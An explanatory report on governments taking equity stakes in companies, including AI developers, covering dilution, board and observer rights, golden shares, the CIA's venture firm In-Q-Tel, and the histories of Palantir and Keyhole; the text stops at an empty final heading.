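# State venture funding of AI developers and what it does to security and oversight

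## What does it mean for a state to hold shares in a startup?

In state venture funding, a government or a government-funded body buys shares in young private companies. Governments have long funded companies through grants, loans and contracts, but shares make the state a part-owner. The state gains if the company grows and loses if it fails, and it may also get some say over the company's decisions or some information about its internal workings.

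Governments used to buy shares mostly in emergencies. *Equity Stakes* (Sancho, 2026) ties earlier peaks to bank restructuring in Europe in 2009, bailouts in South Africa in 2019 and the pandemic in 2020. That changed in 2025, when the United States took stakes in strategic companies after fifteen years without any, Britain backed lithium extraction and China invested in semiconductors. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counts 37 American deals worth $27.6 billion from January 2025 to the end of July 2026. Some states now also own parts of companies that build advanced AI models. Whether that makes those companies safer or easier to oversee depends first on what a share entitles its holder to.

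### Rounds, valuation and dilution

A startup that needs money creates new shares and sells them, usually in a series of rounds: a seed round with friends, family and early backers, then a Series A, a Series B and so on. In each round the company and its investors agree on a valuation, the worth of the whole company, which determines how much of it a given sum buys. The investor's stake also depends on whether the valuation includes the new money. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2024), gives the example of an investor who offers $250,000 at a valuation of $1 million. If the $1 million excludes the new money (a pre-money valuation), the company is worth $1.25 million after the investment and the investor owns 20%. If it includes the new money (a post-money valuation), the investor owns 25%.

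Every later round adds shares, so the percentage of everyone who does not buy more goes down. This is dilution. Take an invented case. A state fund pays $3 million in a round that gives the company a post-money valuation of $150 million. Say there are now 100 million shares at $1.50 each; the fund holds 2 million of them, or 2%. The company then raises money twice more, and each time the new shares make up 20% of the total once the round is over. After 25 million new shares the total is 125 million, and the fund's 2 million come to 1.6%. After another 31.25 million the total is 156.25 million and the fund is down to 1.28%. The short way to get there is 2% × 0.8 × 0.8. (If "20% new shares" meant 20% of the old total, the answer would be 1.39%, so it is worth checking which one a company has in mind.)

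The fund's voting power has shrunk, but it has not necessarily lost money. If investors in the last round paid $15 a share, its holding is worth $30 million, ten times what it cost. Some investors negotiate the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep their percentage, but they have to pay the new price. To stay at 2%, the fund would have to buy 2% of each new issue, which would cost about $9.4 million in the last round alone, three times its original investment.

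### Votes, seats and papers

Holders of common stock can typically vote on who sits on the board of directors and on some large decisions, such as a takeover. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which gets them paid before common holders if someone buys the company and often has narrower voting rights, for instance to elect a particular director or approve a major transaction. A fund with 1.28% of the votes and no special rights can do almost nothing on its own. A state that wants control through votes has to buy a much larger stake. In the financial crisis the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for roughly 60% of the company, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), and it lost about $10 billion when it sold.

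A board seat is more useful to a state than a small block of votes. Directors vote on board decisions, and in Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, they have nearly unlimited access to company information. They also owe the company fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations of care and loyalty. These duties put a civil servant on the board in an awkward position, because the government may want something that is bad for the company.

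Board observers avoid the problem because they attend meetings, read the papers and ask questions but have no vote and owe no fiduciary duty. In *The Board Observer*, Gasaway and Winter (2025) say the arrangement is common because founders have grown reluctant to give up board seats, so the lead investor in a round may get one while the others settle for an observer or a quarterly update. In a January 2024 survey, 82% of venture funds said they used observers. The contract sets out what observers may see and their duty to keep it confidential. It often excludes privileged legal advice and sometimes trade secrets. Still, Congress thought the access important enough to let the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments for security risks, review a small foreign stake in a critical-technology company if it comes with an observer seat.

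Investors can also ask for information rights, which are contractual claims to see certain documents. MoFo ScaleUp's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets* lists the usual ones: annual and quarterly accounts, sometimes monthly figures, an updated table of who owns what, and the budget and business plan for the coming year. Some investors also get a general right to request information on the company's business, or a right to inspect its premises and books. Companies typically grant these rights only to investors above a certain size, which our $3 million fund might not reach. The list is financial, and nothing in it plainly entitles an investor to source code or to the results of a safety evaluation (a test for dangerous abilities or behavior in an AI model), so a state that wants those would have to write them into the deal.

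A larger stake does not always give a shareholder more information or control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, or 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat or information rights, and it must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. A venture fund with a 1.28% stake and an observer seat would have more formal access to a company's information than the US government has to Intel's.

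The Intel deal also includes a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. For five years the government may buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other firms, falls below 51%. The warrant mainly deters Intel from selling that business, because a sale when the share price is well above $20 would give the government cheap stock at the other shareholders' expense. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts warrants among federal holdings but marks unexercised ones separately, since the government does not yet own the shares.

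Golden shares go furthest in separating control from financial interest. A golden share is a small or nominal holding that lets a government veto named decisions. Britain made golden shares familiar in the 1980s, when it sold off state companies but wanted to keep some control over them. The United States got its first in June 2025, as a condition for letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. S&P Global reported that it consists of one share of Class G preferred stock. According to the Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, the share carries no economic interest, but it lets the government appoint one independent director and veto plant closures, a move of the headquarters, the transfer of jobs abroad and cuts to the $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel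 Corporation*, Trump (2025) appointed a government lawyer, the chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, as the independent director.

The power had already proved useful. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, and then reversed itself. The Harvard article describes this as a veto, but in a statement printed in Transport Topics (2025), the White House mentioned only "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". If the White House is right, the government got its way without formally using the share.

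### Where a small shareholder gets its influence

A small stake brings few votes, so a state that owns one has to get influence through the seats, rights and vetoes in its contract, described above, or by buying from the company. In-Q-Tel (2024), the nonprofit that invests on behalf of the CIA and other US agencies, describes itself as a non-controlling investor and offers companies a paid work program as well as equity investment. A first government customer can easily matter more to a startup with little revenue than a shareholder with 1.28%.

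A government can also tax a company, refuse it a license or block its exports, and the company knows this when they negotiate over shares. *Equity as Tribute* (Gans, 2026) models how this affects the price. In an invented example that follows the paper's logic, owners hold a company worth $100 billion and expect that, once the government has 10%, kinder policy will raise its value to $110 billion. Their remaining 90% would be worth $99 billion, so they come out ahead if the government pays anything over $1 billion for a stake worth $11 billion. If they expect a value of $112 billion, they gain even by giving the stake away. A government that can threaten harsher policy beforehand can push the price down to whatever minimum the law allows. Gans concludes that an outsider cannot tell from the owners' consent whether the deal was good for them. The model is theoretical and doesn't prove that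 any actual company gave up shares as tribute, but it is a reason to look beyond the fact that both sides agreed.

### Who invests, and for whom

State investors differ in where their money comes from and what they hope to get for it.

| Investor | Who pays | What it wants | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence venture arm | Intelligence agencies | Products its agencies can use | The agencies and its own board |
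| Defense fund | A defense ministry, or several allied ones | Military technology and reliable suppliers | Ministers and, through them, legislators |
| Sovereign fund | The treasury, oil income or profits of state companies | Financial return, national development or both | A finance ministry, a ruler or a board, depending on the country |
| Chinese government guidance fund | Central, provincial or city governments, with state firms and private investors adding money | Growth in industries that official plans favor, often close to home | The government body that set it up |

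The categories are imprecise, and sovereign funds in particular have little in common beyond state ownership. Universal Asset Owners' *When the state joins the cap table* contrasts Gulf funds, which often mix investment with national development, with Alaska's, which distributes returns from the state's natural resources to its citizens. Singapore's Temasek is the standard example of a fund whose managers work somewhat independently of politicians.

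Much of the recent American buying fits none of the four rows. By Hillman's count, the Department of Commerce, an ordinary civilian department, announced 24 of the deals and the Department of Defense seven. It is harder to say whom a department answers to as a shareholder than whom a fund answers to. Roytburg (2026) says in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* that the new American holdings appear in no budget document and that no watchdog oversees them.

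### The price of a stake in frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Training one means running huge numbers of specialized chips for weeks or months, in data centers that somebody has to build and power. The company pays for most of this before the model earns anything, and then starts on the next model, which usually costs more. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index figure of $285.9 billion for private investment in American AI in 2025.

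An ordinary venture investment would buy almost none of a developer worth $500 billion. In-Q-Tel put between $1 million and $3 million into a company, according to Fortune's *Venture capitalism for spy games* (2013), and $3 million would buy 0.0006% of such a developer. The 2% stake in the invented example would cost $10 billion. A few sovereign funds can pay that much, and some already hold shares in frontier developers. Other states would need a way to get shares without paying the market price. The U.S. government paid for its Intel shares with grants it had already awarded but not yet paid out, and it got its U.S. Steel share in return for approving the company's sale.

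### Four roles toward one company

A state can be a company's owner, customer and regulator, and its intelligence agencies can have an interest in what the company makes or knows. Governments have long held any one of these roles without much difficulty, but problems start when they combine them.

Suppose a developer finds before release that its new model is very good at discovering flaws in widely used software. The regulator wants to delay the release until the flaws are fixed. The owner loses money each month the release is delayed. The military customer wants the model now, and the security service may want the flaws left unfixed so it can exploit them. Separate offices representing these interests can debate the release, partly in public, but if one office represents several of them, outsiders cannot tell which interest prevailed or whether anyone argued the other side.

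Most writers on state shareholding worry about a narrower version of this conflict. BizWest (2026) lists the state's roles as regulator, customer, grant-maker, tax collector and shareholder, but does not mention its intelligence agencies. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Return of the Shareholder State Affects Corporate Governance* argues that strategic ownership succeeds only when governments clearly separate their role as shareholder from their role as regulator. Pargendler's *State Ownership and Corporate Governance* draws on experience in the United States, Brazil, China and Europe to show that the conflict can affect corporate law, and therefore also companies in which the state owns no shares.

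The Harvard article on U.S. Steel, by contrast, counts the mixture as an advantage. It argues that a regulator can only set fixed limits in advance, whereas a government with a golden share can listen to the company and decide case by case, and the company has to put the national interest first. This is a fair point about steel plants, since anyone can see whether a plant is open, but it is weaker for an AI model because the public often cannot see what the government asked for or what the company gave up.

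The owner's temptation to bend a safety rule depends on the size of the stake and on who keeps the profit. If the company in the example gains $1 billion in value, a 1.28% stake gains $12.8 million. No treasury would bend a safety rule for that amount, but it might tempt a small fund such as In-Q-Tel, which uses the returns on its shares for its own purposes.

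## How does the CIA's venture firm, In-Q-Tel, work?

The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 because it had fallen behind in computing and the leading companies did not want to sell to it. In the 1950s and 1960s the agency had ordered its own breakthroughs, including the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites, but by the 1990s commercial firms had taken the lead. Rick Yannuzzi, a member of the start-up team, writes in the CIA's *In-Q-Tel* that many people in Silicon Valley knew little about what the agency needed.

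Many small companies also avoided government contracts because of the costs of complying with the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. In 1998 a CIA group looked for a way around this. It considered the model of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, along with federally funded research centers and ordinary procurement, and decided that none could keep up with the commercial market. A private corporation could buy shares, carry money over from year to year, ignore civil service pay scales and skip most of the procurement rules.

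Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, founded In-Q-Tel in February 1999 at the CIA's request. As a nonprofit, it has no shareholders to take profits, and its certificate of incorporation requires that any remaining assets go to the US government if it closes. The CIA gave it a five-year charter and a funding contract that they renewed every year. Its link to the CIA was public from the first press announcement. The firm took only unclassified work because it would have lost its business partners' trust by taking on secret projects.

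In-Q-Tel tried two other approaches before it became an investor. It first looked for a contractor to assemble existing products for the CIA, with disappointing results. Then it published specific requirements and asked for bids, but two of the projects went to SAIC, an established intelligence contractor and not the kind of company In-Q-Tel was meant to reach. In September 1999 two newspapers described In-Q-Tel as the CIA's venture capital firm, and that label quickly drew ideas from more than 250 small companies, although In-Q-Tel preferred to call itself a "venture catalyst".

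### What the 2001 review found

Congress ordered an independent assessment of whether the In-Q-Tel experiment was worth the money. The resulting report, Business Executives for National Security's *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), came from a panel of thirty executives from venture capital, banking, law and technology. Several of them were skeptical at first, and asked why the government should compete with private investors and whether the arrangement was legal.

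After more than 100 interviews, the panel decided that the model made sense and that its potential advantage to the CIA outweighed the risk. In two years In-Q-Tel had looked at over 750 proposals and signed contracts for 23. Five technologies were ready for the agency to use or try out, and three pilots had taken place. One product helped CIA staff brief the president-elect.

Most of the problems were inside the CIA. New software for the classified network had to go through up to six review boards and 136 procedural steps. Analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the press than from their own agency, and some offices saw In-Q-Tel's budget as a tax on their own. Congress, the CIA and In-Q-Tel each defined success differently. The panel advised In-Q-Tel to serve only the CIA until it had succeeded there, and recommended no further reviews before July 2004 apart from required audits and oversight.

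This praise deserves some caution because the CIA chose the group that ran the assessment, and no investment had yet made a return. The only evidence that intelligence work had improved came from a few satisfied users, one of whom said a new tool did in minutes what technicians had expected to take two or three days. The criticism of the CIA is more credible because the agency had little reason to want it published.

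### Who pays and who decides

The CIA had paid In-Q-Tel about $81 million by June 2001, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* (German, 2025) puts the firm's current public funding at around $100 million a year, and tax records show assets of roughly $1 billion. Its revenue in 2024 was $108.3 million.

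The CIA is also no longer the only client. *Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology* (Rubinson, 2026), a slide presentation by an In-Q-Tel vice president, lists the agencies by the year they joined. The Pentagon's mapping agency was the first newcomer, in 2001, the same year the panel advised against expanding. The FBI followed in 2004, the National Security Agency in 2009, Customs and Border Protection and the British and Australian intelligence services in 2018, and the Department of Energy in 2026.

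In-Q-Tel's board of trustees hires the chief executive and sets strategy. Under 2001 rules, the board or its finance committee had to approve any investment above $250,000. The CIA has no power to approve deals. It received notice of each share purchase, and its liaison office sat as an observer on In-Q-Tel's internal review board. The CIA had roughly the same position at In-Q-Tel that In-Q-Tel has at the companies it backs. Part of each employee's pay went into a fund that invested in the same companies, so staff stood to gain personally if a company did well.

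The panel foresaw that In-Q-Tel's relationship with the CIA would change if the firm made money. Under an agreement in force in 2001, half of the net proceeds from investments went back into In-Q-Tel's projects for the CIA, and the other half paid for technology projects that the CIA picked, giving priority to its own needs. As the firm grew richer, the CIA would be less able to steer it through the yearly budget and would have to rely more on the contract's terms. In-Q-Tel's assets of $1 billion equal ten years of public funding at the current rate. Some of that is presumably in shares that the firm could not sell quickly, but a threat to withhold next year's money is surely weaker than it was in 2001.

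### A deal from request to purchase

A deal starts with an agency's problem. In 1999 the CIA's liaison office, the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, asked the agency's 80 or more offices what they needed and got about 500 suggestions. It merged them, removed those it could not describe without revealing secrets, and ended up with a short list called the Problem Set. Early entries included browsing the internet without being observed and finding hidden relationships in data. The list became part of In-Q-Tel's contract.

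The liaison office then passes the list on. In 2001 the office had 13 employees, who also handled security, counterintelligence and the contract. In-Q-Tel depended heavily on the office because only a handful of the firm's staff had security clearances. The rest could know that the CIA wanted better search software without knowing what the agency was searching for.

Next, In-Q-Tel looks for a company. Its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told German that it looks into about 1,000 companies a year and that its associates find many of them by reading the trade press and cold-calling. It puts promising ones through a much tougher technical examination than most investors do. One founder recalled "a bunch of PhDs sitting in my office for two or three months". In-Q-Tel also checks the company's accounts, management and security.

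If the company passes, the two sides negotiate a work program, which is a contract to adapt the product to meet the agency's needs, and usually shares or warrants as well. According to the panel, every share purchase came with an order for work, but some orders came without a share purchase. Molzahn (2003), in *The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model*, estimated that only about half of the deals included shares.

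Under the contract, the company owns what it invents, and the government normally gets a free, permanent license to use the invention for government purposes. When the company and In-Q-Tel both pay for a piece of software, the license may cover the CIA alone. Some companies would not accept even that, and by 2001 the CIA had waived patent rights nine times to save a deal. The license covers only what the work program produces, so for an AI company its scope would depend heavily on whether the program produced a small add-on or a whole adapted model.

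The company then builds a prototype, which In-Q-Tel tests in an unclassified imitation of the CIA's working environment. If the prototype works, a CIA office pilots it. Pilots used to stall because offices had not budgeted for products they did not expect, so the CIA created a separate fund for them. According to Molzahn, the pilots normally ran for 12 to 18 months, and seven were active in early 2002.

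Pilot projects can go badly. The startup Altaeros built an unmanned blimp to carry a communications antenna. An agency that German could not name was interested because it was paying millions for something less capable. The blimp tore apart during the demonstration flight for the agency. Altaeros kept spending on the design, the agency suggested a stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers, and the next version worked.

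After a successful pilot, the agency can buy the product under a separate contract. In-Q-Tel's products get no preference at this stage and have to compete with any rivals. However, if the agency already has a license to use the software, it can more easily justify buying from that company without a competition. Both the agency and In-Q-Tel can drop a product at any point. In-Q-Tel stopped one failing project early and saved two-thirds of the contract's value.

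### The step that gives influence

The work program gives In-Q-Tel more influence over a company than its shares do, because it determines what the company's engineers work on. By March 2001, In-Q-Tel had put $2.6 million into shares and more than eleven times as much, $30.1 million, into programs, pilots and prototypes. The proportions are similar today. Rubinson gives a typical share purchase of $250,000 to $500,000 and technology development agreements, the new name for work programs, of up to $5 million. In a company worth $25 million, $500,000 buys a 2% stake, while a $5 million contract could be more than the company earns in a year.

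In-Q-Tel can't promise a startup the government sale it hopes for, because the agency decides what to buy, but it can introduce the startup to the right people and explain what they want. This influence depends on the company being small. A developer that spends billions on computing would not redesign a model for $5 million, although it might for a large enough customer.

If the state mainly wants information, In-Q-Tel's vetting of companies may be worth more to it than either the shares or the contract. In-Q-Tel writes up its research on new companies for the agencies, including companies it never invests in. The state therefore learns about many more companies than it partly owns, and does so before buying any shares. A CIA science director once told Bowsher that part of In-Q-Tel's value was "no surprises", because whenever somebody mentioned a new technology, In-Q-Tel had already briefed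 the agency on it.

The checks that Rubinson describes, however, cover only whether the technology works, whether the company is financially sound and whether it is secure enough for government partners. They could show an agency that an AI model is useful and that its maker is well protected against spies. A regulator would also want to know whether the model itself is dangerous, which would require a different examination.

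### How large it is, and what changed in 2026

In-Q-Tel had made more than 850 investments by April 23, 2026, about 15% of them in companies outside the United States. Rubinson counts 30 in Britain, 25 each in Canada and Australia, 14 in Germany and four in Japan, where the firm has backed the AI developer Sakana AI. In-Q-Tel does not disclose how much it has invested overall, but German used 25 years of tax filings to estimate a total of at least $1.8 billion. Spread across 800 companies, that would average about $2.25 million each.

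The firm says that private investors put in around $40 for every dollar it invests in a company, but its investment did not necessarily attract that money. If a startup raises $20.5 million, including $500,000 from In-Q-Tel, the ratio is 40 to 1 even if every other investor committed first. In 2001 the panel noted that the firm was more likely to invest where other venture funds had already done so, which raises the ratio further. Still, some investors follow its lead. Paul Kwan of the venture firm General Catalyst told German that the technical vetting was unpleasant but "worth it to get that stamp of approval".

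In May 2026 Bowsher announced that In-Q-Tel would make fewer, larger investments, with a focus on autonomous systems, critical infrastructure and supplying forces under attack. He told Axios (*In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage*) that the firm aimed to get technology into use faster, and pointed to Ukraine, where technology that works today may not work in six weeks. About a dozen of In-Q-Tel's roughly 180 staff left or lost their jobs.

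In-Q-Tel's range for share purchases was the same in 2026 as in its 2024 slides, so larger bets do not necessarily mean larger stakes. The ceiling for contract work rose from $3 million, which then included strategic investment, to $5 million. Even the $5 million figure is not new, because Molzahn reported a total commitment of up to that amount per company in 2002, when a dollar bought considerably more. The firm has changed more in what it looks for. It began by searching for office software that the CIA could share with ordinary businesses, and its chief executive now talks about cheap unmanned weapons platforms and junior officers in the next war.

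Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026) carries the October announcement of an agreement between the CIA, In-Q-Tel and the research arm of the Department of War, the name the Department of Defense now uses. The agreement gives the department "structured access" to In-Q-Tel's scouting and its portfolio of young companies. In-Q-Tel will search for and vet technology in six areas, the first of which is applied artificial intelligence, and the department will find military units willing to adopt it. The goal for the first 12 months is to move prototypes from the laboratory to field trials with combatant commands.

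The announcement does not define "structured access." It could mean introductions and summaries, or the technical files that In-Q-Tel compiles when it vets a company. A founder who gave In-Q-Tel internal company information in 2023 to win an intelligence customer might welcome the Pentagon as a second customer, or might have preferred to be asked first.

### Counterparts abroad

Britain's National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which the government and the state-owned British Business Bank launched in 2018, is the fund most similar to In-Q-Tel. It too invests alongside private investors in dual-use companies (ones whose products suit both civilian and security customers). But it also puts money into private venture funds, which choose companies themselves, so the state is sometimes less directly involved with a startup than In-Q-Tel would be.

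The NATO Innovation Fund has more than €1 billion from 24 member states, not including the United States. It buys shares in companies and other funds, and its managers make investment decisions independently of the governments that fund it. Because so many governments back it, no single intelligence service can write its list of problems, and none has a direct way to turn a request into a pilot, as the CIA does through In-Q-Tel.

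In 2017 Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, offered companies up to 2 million shekels (somewhat over half a million dollars at the time) for a research project through its Libertad fund. In return the Mossad got a non-exclusive license to use the technology, and the company kept the intellectual property. Libertad thus bought the work and the license, the parts of an In-Q-Tel deal that an agency can use, but took no shares. This is good evidence that an intelligence service can get a product without becoming a shareholder. Shares add a chance of profit and a place at board meetings, so a government that wants neither could do without them.

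### Does the money help the companies?

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015), the best-known international comparison, covers companies in 25 countries that raised venture capital between 2000 and 2008. It compares companies with only private investors, only government-sponsored investors, or both. Companies with both raised more money than those with only private backers, and much more than those with only government backers. They were also more likely to list on a stock market or be taken over, the two usual ways investors get paid, and most of that advantage came from the additional money.

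The study also compared whole markets to test whether government funds displace private investors who would have invested anyway. Where government-sponsored funds were more active, more companies got venture capital and each got more of it, which suggests that public money mostly added to private money. The comparison is observational, so some of the difference may reflect which companies and markets attract government investors. A listing or takeover also benefits shareholders but may not benefit the public, which put up part of the money.

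In-Q-Tel fits the successful pattern, since it almost always invests alongside private funds and supplies a small part of the total. There is much less direct evidence about its own companies. In 2004 a researcher at the Air Force Institute of Technology interviewed the chief executives of a dozen of them. The interviews help show what the vetting is like for a company, but they don't compare these companies with similar ones that In-Q-Tel turned down. German notes that In-Q-Tel had invested in 32 of the 100 companies on a 2025 list of fast-growing defense startups, far more than any other fund. But with over 800 investments, it had many chances to appear on the list, which leaves out its failures. A proper test would require the names of all the companies it backed and those it rejected at the last stage, and In-Q-Tel keeps some of its investments secret.

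## What did intelligence backing do for Palantir and Keyhole?

In-Q-Tel's two best-known investments are Palantir, whose software searches and links large collections of data, and Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth. By the time In-Q-Tel had backed 225 companies, it had evaluated 13,500 business plans, or about sixty for each investment. Its slides from that time list Palantir and Keyhole among the products it had brought into intelligence agencies for a pilot. People remember these two companies because they succeeded, so they show what intelligence backing can do for a company but are a poor guide to its usual effect.

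### How Palantir came to In-Q-Tel

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, started Palantir in 2003 with Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen, Joe Lonsdale and Nathan Gettings. According to Washingtonian's *Killer App* (2012), automatic fraud filters became useless once criminals worked out what triggered them. PayPal did better with software that let investigators, many of them former police officers, sift through transactions and map the connections between suspects. After the September 11 attacks, Thiel and his partners thought intelligence analysts could find terrorists in much the same way.

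Venture investors wanted the next Facebook and distrusted government work. Fast Company's *From CIA cash to local police* retells Karp's account of a meeting with Michael Moritz of Sequoia Capital, who spent most of it doodling on a notepad. A partner at another firm also declined but suggested that Palantir try In-Q-Tel.

The people involved remember the next step differently. Cohen said that he and another founder spent eight weeks building a demonstration for Gilman Louie, who then ran In-Q-Tel. In Louie's version, given in doc.surf's *Palantir Technologies*, the founders arrived with some ideas but no clear problem to solve, listened to his suggestions and made a mock-up in two weeks. Lonsdale writes in *Why We Built Palantir* that the founders themselves decided to start with intelligence agencies and the military. Each of them may overstate his own role. Still, In-Q-Tel probably did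 not turn Palantir toward intelligence work, because a company that pitches to the CIA's venture firm already has such customers in mind.

In-Q-Tel reportedly invested about $2 million in Palantir. Palantir began looking for money in 2004 and Louie left In-Q-Tel in January 2006, so the pitch took place between those dates. Palantir refused board seats to its investors, including In-Q-Tel. In-Q-Tel lists observer seats and information rights among its usual terms, which Palantir may have granted.

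### What the analysts changed

In-Q-Tel's staff liked Palantir's demonstration, then asked whether anyone at the company had a security clearance or had worked with an intelligence agency, and whether it at least had advisers who had done such work. The Velvet Rocket's *Peter Thiel's Golden Touch* (2009) reports that the answer to each question was no. In-Q-Tel still arranged for the engineers to meet intelligence analysts, and for about two years they returned to Washington every other week with a revised product.

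Karp estimates that he and Cohen held more than 300 meetings with likely users, most of whom were low-ranking. Some gave only a first name and would not say where they worked. One host introduced Cohen as "Mr. Two Weeks" because he could supply anything the analysts wanted in that time. Cohen said the team also watched how analysts used the software, since the analysts did not always ask for what they needed.

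The meetings shaped the product in ways that are still visible. Analysts wanted to search their own databases and see what colleagues in other agencies had, but their agencies needed to keep secrets from people without the right clearance. Palantir therefore attached access rules to individual pieces of information instead of whole databases. An analyst cleared for informants' reports but not for drone video could search for a suspect and get the reports without the video. The software also recorded who had read or changed each item, so a supervisor could check for misuse. Karp presents these controls as a way to fight terrorism without giving up civil liberties.

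Early customers also showed Palantir that it had misjudged what they needed. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's thirteenth employee and now its chief technology officer, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar* that the company designed its first product for customers who had already combined their data. Customers said they had, but the data was "a complete mess". Palantir therefore had to build tools to combine the data before anyone could analyze it, and Sankar says those tools became more valuable than the analysis. They were also the starting point for Foundry, which Palantir developed for businesses. Gotham, its military and intelligence product, now runs on Foundry.

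Palantir's most unusual pilot took place inside the CIA. An unnamed official told Washingtonian that the agency let Palantir install its software in the counterterrorism center, on a network that carried some of the government's most secret intelligence, and use some of that intelligence in demonstrations. Palantir worked there for several months without pay. By mid-2008 it still had no government contract and no revenue, although In-Q-Tel had been making introductions for it for more than two years.

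### From the CIA to soldiers, police and hospitals

Palantir got its first contract soon afterwards. Karp would not name the customer, and the magazine's sources disagreed on whether it was the CIA or a Defense Department group that worked against roadside bombs. The software then spread through its users. Analysts who had tried it recommended it to friends at other agencies. Soldiers in the field asked their commanders to buy it, then asked intelligence organizations to send reports in a format the software could read. This gave those organizations a reason to use it too.

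Palantir's sales through one common type of federal contract rose from nearly $1.2 million in fiscal 2008 to $5.8 million in 2009 and $7.4 million in 2010. These figures exclude other contracts and private customers, and outsiders estimated its total 2011 revenue at just over $250 million. By early 2012 its customers included the FBI, the Marine Corps, the military's special operations command, the New York and Los Angeles police, and JPMorgan Chase.

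A murder investigation led Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to become a Palantir customer. In February 2011 a Mexican drug cartel killed Jaime Zapata, an ICE agent, and investigators used Palantir to trace the cartel's members through informants' reports, intercepted messages and drone footage. The operation led to 676 arrests across several countries, including that of the suspected killer. Seven months later the government bought licenses for 1,150 investigators and analysts at $7.5 million a year. It did not seek bids from some of Palantir's competitors because, it said, analysts had already tried three other products and found them inadequate. ICE also enforces immigration law, so the software was now available to an agency whose powers extend far beyond cartel cases. By May 2025 the second Trump administration had spent $113 million on Palantir contracts at the Pentagon and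 ICE's parent department, Homeland Security.

Civil liberties groups have criticized police use of Gotham, calling it predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Karp rejects the description.

Palantir employees were also willing to use the software against private targets. In the fall of 2010, several of them and two other contractors proposed to a law firm that they compile dossiers on opponents of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Palantir's share of the work was to cost $1.1 million. The plan never went ahead because hackers published emails from one of the other contractors in February 2011. Karp apologized and said he had not known about it.

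Having In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture arm, as a shareholder did not guarantee Palantir good relations with the CIA. In early 2012 some current and former officials complained that Palantir's software struggled with extremely large databases and took a long time to set up. *Palantir's Relationship With America's Spies Has Been Worse Than You'd Think* (Alden, 2017) reports that Karp told staff in the summer of 2015 that the CIA was "recalcitrant" and did not like Palantir, and that the relationship with the National Security Agency (NSA) had ended. In-Q-Tel was still a shareholder in December 2014, but its small stake evidently did not oblige the agencies to keep buying from Palantir or oblige Palantir to keep them satisfied.

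The Army took the longest to adopt Palantir. In 2011 at least half a dozen members of Congress pressed it to give Palantir a chance in Afghanistan, but it gave the contract to the company's main competitor. It was still using its own data analysis tool in 2013. But in August 2025 it signed an agreement that combines 75 Palantir contracts and could be worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to Komo's software directory entry *AI & Data Analytics Platform*. The agreement does not commit the Army to spending that amount.

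Palantir's health work began with fraud detection and grew quickly during the pandemic. Its Foundry software supported the British National Health Service's response to COVID-19, and another of its programs helped allocate vaccines in the United States. In December 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration gave Palantir a $44.4 million contract. Lonsdale counts 35 countries that used its platform in their pandemic response. Hospitals need to combine patchy records from many places and limit who can see them, much as intelligence agencies do, so Palantir did not have to change the purpose of a product shaped by intelligence analysts to sell it to new buyers.

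Palantir went public in 2020 and had its first profitable quarters around the turn of 2023. It has grown fast since. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reports that revenue from the US government reached $953 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 96% from $486 million a year earlier. At that rate, about every five hours the government pays Palantir as much as In-Q-Tel originally invested. Revenue from American businesses grew faster, by 148% to $984 million, and overtook US government revenue for the first time.

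The US government accounts for about 41% of Palantir's revenue and American businesses for about 43%. The remaining 16% comes from abroad and includes sales to foreign governments, among them Ukraine's military, so governments together may still bring in more than businesses do. Business customers have not replaced the state. Palantir's sales to the US government almost doubled in a year, growing about as fast as its total revenue.

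### Keyhole, from Iraq to Google Earth

In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole in 2003. The company wanted to build a tool for the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which was already an In-Q-Tel client. German repeats In-Q-Tel's account that within weeks the agency was using Keyhole's technology to support American troops in Iraq.

That was much faster than Palantir's progress through years of unpaid meetings, probably because the mapping agency already had the pictures and urgently needed to show them to people, whereas Palantir had to persuade agencies to link their secret data. But the claim relies on In-Q-Tel's word, and it doesn't show what the troops did with the maps or how much difference the maps made.

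Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and launched a commercial version of Keyhole's product, Google Earth, the following year. In-Q-Tel received Google shares for its stake, and in 2005 it sold 5,636 of them for about $2.2 million. Google was then worth more than $100 billion, so the holding came to about 0.002% of the company, and In-Q-Tel could no longer have influenced the product by voting its shares.

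Palantir went on selling to the agencies that had tested its software. Google, which had a much larger business elsewhere, bought Keyhole and decided what its software was for. That software became Google Earth, which has now been a consumer product for more than twenty years, while its military beginnings lasted only a year or two. Palantir and Keyhole had the same state investor at about the same age, so the investor alone cannot explain how differently they turned out.

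### Four meanings of "access"

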